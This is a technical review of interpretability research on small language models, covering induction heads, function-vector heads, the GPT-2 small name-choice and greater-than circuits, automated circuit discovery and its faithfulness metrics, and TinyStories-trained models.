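### Which evidence is causal

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning appear together in dozens of models, so they are probably connected, but the heads may not cause the jump. Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility that the jump happens when a model first learns to chain attention heads across layers. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms that appear at once, and a larger model would have room for more of the others.

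They ran two kinds of experiment to get beyond correlation. The first changed the architecture. Induction heads can't normally form in a one-layer model, so the researchers gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that blends each position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the blend between 0 and 1. With this change the one-layer model went through the jump, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. Being able to match on the previous token is therefore enough to produce the jump in a tiny model. The experiment can't show what else a 40-layer model relies on.

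The second experiment removed heads one at a time by setting their output to zero, while holding all attention patterns at their normal-run values. It made more than 50,000 removals across checkpoints. In the small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context score came from induction heads. The results looked similar in small models with MLP layers but were harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that are merely tuned to its usual output, and a second head that does the same job can make the first seem less important than it is.

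They didn't remove heads in the full-scale models because of the cost. A larger model has more heads to test, each test takes longer, and every one used 10,000 texts. That left the following evidence, with the strength that Olsson and colleagues assigned to it:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context score appear together | Correlational, medium | Correlational, medium | Correlational, medium; few checkpoints |
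| Changing the architecture shifts both | Causal, medium | Causal, medium | Weak; tried only with one and two layers |
| Removing heads lowers the score | Causal, strong | Causal; strong for "some", medium for "most" | Not done |
| Heads also match abstract patterns | Not used | Not used | Makes the claim plausible |
| The known mechanism should help prediction | Strong for "some", weak for "most" | Strong for "some" | Medium for "some" |
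| Measurements look alike at all sizes | Not used | Not used | Analogy |

"Some" and "most" refer to how much in-context learning induction heads explain. Nothing in the table directly tests whether they explain most of it in full-scale models.

The evidence on abstract patterns comes from a few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. While the model processed a translation, one head attended to the matching word in an earlier version of the text in another language. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether a month or a colour comes first and whether an animal or a fruit follows. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also scored highly for prefix matching on random tokens (0.85 and 0.94), so they didn't match only abstract patterns, but the translation head's copying score was only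 0.20. A few examples can't show how much of a model's behaviour such heads explain.

### Induction heads exist at larger sizes, and they copy

Induction heads are well established in language models, at least up to the sizes researchers have tested. All six full-scale models formed them. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported finding candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, including the 2.7-billion-parameter version. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives prefix-matching scores for eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

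Induction heads in small and large models behave the same way but may work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also has a second kind, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts it forward by one. Their own models couldn't do this because those models didn't add positional information to the residual stream. Where induction heads form also varies with model size. They form in the last layer of the small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models.

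A high induction score doesn't guarantee that a head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each model and measured the effect on copying. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP layer next to the head often did at least as much damage. Removing a single head is a demanding test, since a model usually has several induction heads.

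Removing all the induction heads has a much larger effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it could do part of the task another way.

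Larger models also have another way to copy meaningful text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They suspected that some heads copy whole words instead of single tokens. To find these heads, they used words that the tokeniser splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before the repeated word and measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that raises the probability of the second piece before the model has produced the first is probably carrying the whole word. They call these concept induction heads. They found ordinary token induction heads with a similar test that used random tokens and measured the probability of the very next one.

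Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, and concept heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the word's meaning. Ranking heads by each of these behaviors produced two lists with little overlap.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or convert, and removed the top-ranked heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation and synonyms largely intact, while removing concept heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English in both cases, because either kind of head was enough. Both newer models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

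When asked to repeat a sentence after 32 token heads, about 3% of its attention heads, were removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a short Python loop and wrote different code with the same meaning. Induction heads in large models therefore do copy repeated text, but the literal copying seen in two-layer models is essential only when the model can't use the text's meaning.

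### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

In 2023 two groups independently found that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task it is doing. This representation is now called a function vector, and the heads that produce it are called function-vector heads. To score a head, researchers average its output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert this average into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

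Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, starting with the highest-scoring, and tested it on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt.

In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more. But heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both, yet in most models the best induction heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for function vectors. The damage from removing induction heads could therefore come from heads that also carry task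 information. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but kept the top function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the difference between them grew with model size. Results from a small model may therefore not hold in larger ones.

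Yin and Steinhardt also ran the original loss measure on the same models. From 345 million parameters up, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. So the earlier claim was partly right about the quantity that Olsson and colleagues had measured, and wrong as an account of few-shot learning. (In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads for the loss measure. That sits awkwardly with the 2022 removals, although the models and the method of removal were different.)

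The 2022 data contained a hint of this problem. After the jump, the in-context score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and traced the large models' advantage mostly to the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out. Because the score is so similar for the two models, it is unlikely to measure what makes large models better at learning tasks from examples.

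Concept heads and function-vector heads also seem to do different jobs, despite some overlap. When Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads from one translation prompt into another, Llama-2-7B translated a different word but kept the output language. When they patched function-vector heads, it translated the original word into a different language.

### Training a model without the jump

Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model depended on them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads, and they found none that changed in the other direction. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

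Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. For one of them, they ignored the loss wherever the model could have found the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of all positions. By step 5,000, the normal model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the altered one only 13.3%. Ignoring the loss at the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no effect (93.5%), so the drop in copying didn't come from training on fewer positions.

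The altered model never showed the jump. Only one of its 128 heads ever passed 80% for prefix matching, compared with twelve in the normal model. Even so, it learned tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% after five examples, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded prompts where this happened, the altered model reached 22.1% and the normal one dropped to 15.1%. Three sentence-level tasks account for more than half of that drop, but the altered model also did better on nearly all the other tasks where the two models clearly differed. Function-vector heads also developed in the altered model.

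These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, although two extra seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The altered model also kept some weak prefix matching, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction helps. It does show that the abrupt jump isn't necessary for few-shot learning.

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the in-context score using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The normal model no longer showed the sudden rise, and the two models did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The jump Olsson and colleagues discovered is real, but it comes mostly from the model learning to copy.

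### Why this mechanism was a favourable case

Induction heads are among the mechanisms most likely to appear in models of every size, because they need only two attention layers and their function is simple. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that this function is defined on tokens, the units the model works with, rather than on a concept that researchers bring. The same test, a string of random tokens, therefore works on any language model, whereas a test of how a model handles names or grammar needs prompts that the model can already cope with.

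The mechanism also directly improves next-token prediction, the training objective. Nearly a third of the positions in Şahin and colleagues' training data were predictable by copying, so training strongly favors learning it early in a model of any size. At step 5,000, their altered model had a loss of 3.76 on ordinary text, compared with 2.67 for the normal model. This gap somewhat overstates the value of induction, because the altered model had also learned to avoid repeating itself, but few other single mechanisms could plausibly affect the overall loss as much.

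Function-vector heads are harder to find than induction heads. Finding them requires a list of tasks that the model can do, and they form much later in training. Their scores in Pythia-70M were very low, perhaps because the model is too small for them to develop. Someone who studied only that model would have found the induction heads easily and had little reason to look for anything else.

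## GPT-2 small and the circuit for choosing the right name

An induction head is a single component. To explain how a model does a whole task, researchers have to find every component involved and work out what information passes between them. The best-known attempt is the 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They examined how the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

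### Why so many researchers chose GPT-2 small

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smallest first, because it was unsure how people might misuse a model that writes convincing text. The 124-million-parameter version came out in February, the 355-million one in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November. By then a Cornell survey had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Older papers sometimes call the two smallest versions 117M and 345M because OpenAI originally miscounted their parameters.

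GPT-2 small is a real language model trained on ordinary web pages, so its components have to serve many purposes at once, unlike those of a toy model trained on one task. It also runs on a laptop. Different groups can compare their results directly because head 6 of layer 9 has the same weights in everyone's copy. *IBCircuit* (2026), which proposes a new way of finding circuits, still uses GPT-2 as the "classical model" for such work. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) checks six circuit-finding algorithms against the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, the only model size at which all six fit comfortably. The published circuit is also a useful test because its heads already have assigned roles, so nobody can pick components to suit a new theory. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used it to test an account of how models seem to repair themselves after damage.

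The model has drawbacks as a research subject. According to Microsoft's model catalogue, OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia, but published only a list of the 1,000 most common web domains, so researchers can't check whether a particular sentence was in the training data. OpenAI also released only the final weights for each size, so researchers can't study how a circuit forms during training. GPT-2 small is also the weakest of the four models. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced GPT-2, found that performance rose steadily with size across tasks, so anyone who studies the smallest version has to choose an easy task.

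### Following the names through the model

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this, using 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the positions refer to the sentence about the store.

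| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "and" | Gives the same signal by another route |
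| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

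The researchers found these heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits. Path patching showed that only a few heads directly affect the choice of name. The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to a large sample of names. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

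A head like this would copy "John" just as well, so something must direct its attention to "Mary". When the researchers patched the connections from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, attention shifted to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on two kinds of information: which name is the repeated one (the token signal), or where it first appeared (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated them by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal intact. The results roughly fit

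$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. With the right name and the wrong position, the measured logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the wrong name and the right position it was still 1.77. The heads therefore communicate mostly by pointing to a place in the text.

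This pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. Someone who knew induction heads only from two-layer models would have recognised them here but misjudged their role. In a toy model, an induction head at the second "John" would help to predict "and", but in this circuit, later heads use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how they do this.

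Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. Eight of these form the backup class, although only four of the eight normally behave much like name movers. The negative heads also pushed less against the right answer after the removal, and head 10.7 began to push towards it. The researchers guessed, without direct evidence, that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They also speculated that the negative heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

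The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them apart from the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so they clearly matter in some way that the circuit doesn't explain. The preprint lists 26 attention heads in the circuit, while the abstract that Wang and colleagues submitted to the 2023 ICLR conference gives 28. Both sort the heads into the same number of classes.

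### How the circuit did on its own tests

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other head gives its average output, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

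**Completeness** asks whether the two still match after the same damage. Suppose a model has two mechanisms that can each do the task alone. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both would leave the circuit with nothing while the model carried on. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, then,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

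should be small. It was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, each time choosing from a random sample the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. One of the sets combined a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads, and the researchers couldn't say what such combinations had in common.

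**Minimality** asks whether every head is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each lowered the result from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

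A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its gap to the full model was only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would have been better than the larger circuit, which had twice as many heads. Removing random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search.

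The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model chooses the name that hasn't been repeated, then repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead brought errors down to 0.4%, so the extra sentence wasn't to blame. (They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.)

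The circuit does better than the full model on sentences where both names repeat. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced this to how researchers isolate the circuit: they leave the duplicate-token heads connected to the second "John" but cut off their input from the other words, so the heads can't detect that "Mary" is also a repeat. Restoring the paths from all the repeated names brought the circuit much closer to the full model. The new circuits for these sentences also reuse every component of the original. The heads are therefore more general than the 2022 study had shown, although the exact set of connections did not carry over to these sentences.

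### Comparing years

A second circuit in the same model gives the MLP layers a much larger part. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. If the start year ends in $YY$ and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$, their measure is

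$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. For the altered prompts, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that responds to the start year will then favour every year after 01, including many wrong ones.

Path patching identified seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). The heads attend to the start year, "32", and carry it to the final position, where the MLP layers raise the scores of later years. Layers 9 and 10 do this for all later years, and layer 11 for roughly the next 50. Layer 8 acts mostly through its effect on the other three. No single neuron in layer 10 can make the comparison, because each adds a fixed pattern of scores that its activation only scales up or down. But the combined patterns of the ten most important neurons approximate "greater than", and including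 more neurons improves the approximation.

Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. Such overlaps are easy to spot because both research groups studied the same weights.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real prompt and the rest of the model the altered one. The score was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original score, calculated before rounding. The reverse arrangement gave −36.6%, so the model mostly picked years that were too early. Together, the final experiments take less than 24 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and path patching takes at most an hour of that.

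Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a range of prices. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP layer and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts later years. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model uses other components and repeats "32". They conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers. The circuit might work as a lookup table that the model uses in a range of contexts.

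### Automating the search

Both studies required people to decide what to patch next after each result. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this step into an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the whole model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and works backwards from the output:

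1. Take a node and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what passes along that edge with its value from an altered prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model.
4. If the change is below a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

The measure in step 3 is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the circuit without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

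$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. On IOI, it found nine heads, all among the known 26, in eight minutes on an A100. This run was fairly easy because it used 50 sentences from one template and didn't treat queries, keys and values separately. Runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

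ACDC never found the negative name movers when its goal was a high logit difference, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement. With KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't described. The choice of measure also affected how well ACDC separated edges in the hand-found circuits from the rest, which Conmy and colleagues scored with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. On IOI the score fell from 0.869 to 0.589 when they replaced KL divergence with logit difference. On the greater-than task it fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when they used the probability measure instead. They also warn that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, since they probably include some edges that don't matter and miss some that do.

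### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a more basic problem with the answer key: the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the rest of the model is switched off. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but had tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Using values from a single altered prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ignoring which word a head was acting at. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared used the same method.

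The circuit's score relative to the full model depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first produces substantially higher scores. Dividing first also shows how much individual prompts vary, since a few scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, and these errors cancel out.

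Miller and colleagues also argued that a set of prompts doesn't determine a single correct circuit. They used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in the correct circuit but tested ACDC by swapping in values from other inputs, so ACDC seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the replacement method, ACDC and two rival algorithms all recovered it perfectly.

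Wang and colleagues explained in the original paper that they averaged over sentences with unrelated names because an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that some name is repeated. Their method removes the information the model uses to choose between the names but keeps the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues accept that this is a sensible way to study the choice of name. Studying how the model comes to produce a name at all requires replacing activations with zeros instead, which would probably give a different circuit. The 87% is therefore a legitimate result only for the choice between names, and comparing it with a score from another paper means little unless both used the same method. Arthur Conmy, an author of both the IOI and ACDC papers, helped with the critique.

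Later work found other ways the score depends on the test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a fast gradient-based method to search for IOI circuits in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences where the recipient's name comes first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the opposite order. A circuit found on the opposite order scored only 0.12 on that order. Here the sentences used for the test mattered more than those used for the search. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the published heads also account for the model's mistakes, which an average logit difference can't show.

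### What is particular to GPT-2

Some of the circuit may depend on design choices that other models don't share. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, so later heads can pass on a position like any other information. Many newer models, including Pythia, supply positions only inside the attention heads. The stronger of the two signals in the IOI circuit points to a position, so these models may have to compute that signal differently.

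GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute the output logits. The direct path from a token to the logits is therefore $W_E^{\top} W_E$, which is symmetric, so on this path "Barack" raises the logit for "Obama" as much as "Obama" raises the logit for "Barack". The first MLP layer probably helps to correct this, which might be why removing it reverses the model's preference between the names, while removing any other single MLP layer has little effect.

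The GPT-2 small that researchers have studied comes from a single training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared OpenAI's model with five of the same size that a Stanford group had trained from different seeds on a public imitation of the original data. By the paper's measure, the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI has three heads in OpenAI's model and two in each of the others. The difference may not be due to chance, because the five share a training recipe that OpenAI's model doesn't.

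Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, species that scientists study closely in the hope that much of what they learn applies elsewhere. They expected the kinds of behaviour they had found, such as backup heads and pointers, to recur more widely, but left scaling the approach to larger models as a future challenge. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, as in GPT-2 small, but some of them didn't attend to either name. Hanna and colleagues also wanted studies of larger models to confirm their findings. Others have since traced IOI through Pythia models of several sizes.

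*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared the task across three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. In all six, the researchers could reverse the answer by changing the activations along a selected set of directions. Two simpler edits, each along a single direction, partly reversed it in GPT-2 small but barely affected the other five. When the researchers removed as few directions as possible, erasing the information at the second mention of the subject was enough to reduce GPT-2 small's performance to about chance. In the other models, they also had to erase it at the end of the sentence.

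## TinyStories and SimpleStories models

GPT-2 small can pick the right name at the end of a sentence, but it rarely writes a coherent paragraph. Eldan and Li, both at Microsoft Research, noted in *TinyStories* (2023) that models of about 125 million parameters, including GPT-2 small and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo of the same size, usually become incoherent after a few words, however long they are trained. They wanted to know whether English itself is too hard for a model that small or whether the training text covers too much. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn both how sentences fit together and an immense number of facts.

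Eldan and Li narrowed the data instead of enlarging the model. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. The main difficulty was variety, because these models keep writing similar stories even at higher sampling temperatures. Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and, for each story, randomly drew a verb, a noun and an adjective, along with features such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. When prompted to use "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" in a story with a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl decorating her room in an ancient house until thunder brought the roof down on the decorations.

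### Small models that write coherent stories

Most of the models Eldan and Li trained on these stories had 1 million to 35 million parameters and one to eight layers. Each took at most 30 hours to train on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

Standard benchmarks mostly require a single word or a short phrase as an answer, so they are a poor test of whether a model can tell a story. Eldan and Li instead wrote roughly 50 story openings, many cut off mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 then scored the completions out of ten, as if it were a teacher grading a pupil. In the table, width is the number of values in the residual stream.

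| Model | Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 64 | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories | 128 | 8 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories | 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| TinyStories | 768 | 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 6.68 |
| TinyStories | 768 | 8 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 36 | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
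| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-2. The openings come from children's stories, the only kind of text the TinyStories models were trained on, and the grader helped generate the training data, so it may favour its own style. Still, interpretability researchers need small models that write coherently, and even a single-layer model wrote mostly coherent stories.

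Recall of simple facts seemed to depend more on width, and keeping track of the story more on depth. When Alice and Jack met a girl called Jane who asked their names, a one-layer model had Jack reply "I'm Jane." It got none of the story-tracking prompts right, though it completed some of the factual ones correctly. The narrowest model failed every factual prompt but sometimes kept track of the characters. Depth also mattered for following instructions, such as a list of words to include. At width 768, the instruction-following score rose from 5.81 with one layer to 7.97 with two. The findings on facts and story tracking rest on only nine and six handwritten prompts, respectively, and each model completed each prompt once.

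The TinyStories models weren't copying whole stories. When Eldan and Li gave them the beginnings of training stories, the models wrote endings that differed a good deal from the originals, and most of the five-word sequences in those endings appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li couldn't rule out that the models were filling in stock plots with new details.

### Why narrow data works

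In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested whether small models learn well from TinyStories because its language is simple, as simple speech helps children learn. They rebuilt the story generator with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, and produced one set of stories for small children and another for college-educated readers, which had to use words like "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". They trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters on each set, on the original TinyStories, and on ordinary web text.

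The models trained on stories for adults wrote about as coherently as those trained on children's stories, and became coherent sooner. Models of the same sizes trained on web text were less coherent. Models tended to do better when their training data contained fewer distinct word sequences. Stories generated from a template repeat the same patterns whatever their reading level, so a small model has fewer patterns to learn. This explanation rests on a correlation across a handful of datasets, but it fits the results much better than the comparison with children does. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also found that the models were coherent only on the kind of text they had trained on.

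### Are the parts easier to understand?

Eldan and Li thought their models were easier to interpret than large ones, and offered some preliminary evidence. In a one-layer model with 16 attention heads, several heads attended to tokens at a fixed distance back. Others attended to words that mattered to the story. In a passage about a lost banana, one head attended from "the" and "a" to "banana", and another attended from most words to the characters' names. The fixed-distance heads could help predict small grammatical words, which depend on nearby words, but predicting "banana" requires information from further back.

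The TinyStories paper examined individual neurons by running 20 stories through a model with 1 million parameters and listing the tokens that activated each neuron most. To avoid picking flattering examples, it arbitrarily used the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to actions such as "pushed". The neuron with the highest activation anywhere in the model responded when a story introduced its main character. The two neurons examined in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had no apparent role.

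This comparison shows very little. It covers only two of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 MLP neurons, both from about a quarter of the way through the network instead of near its end. A neuron that responds to legal citations would also look meaningless when tested only on children's stories. The small model whose neurons looked interpretable is the narrowest in the table and could barely keep a story going.

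A larger test, however, found that simple training data doesn't make ordinary neurons easy to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on TinyStories and scored 100 random neurons from each. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the contexts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new contexts would activate it. A model with MLP layers of the usual width scored 60.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

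### What cheap training makes possible

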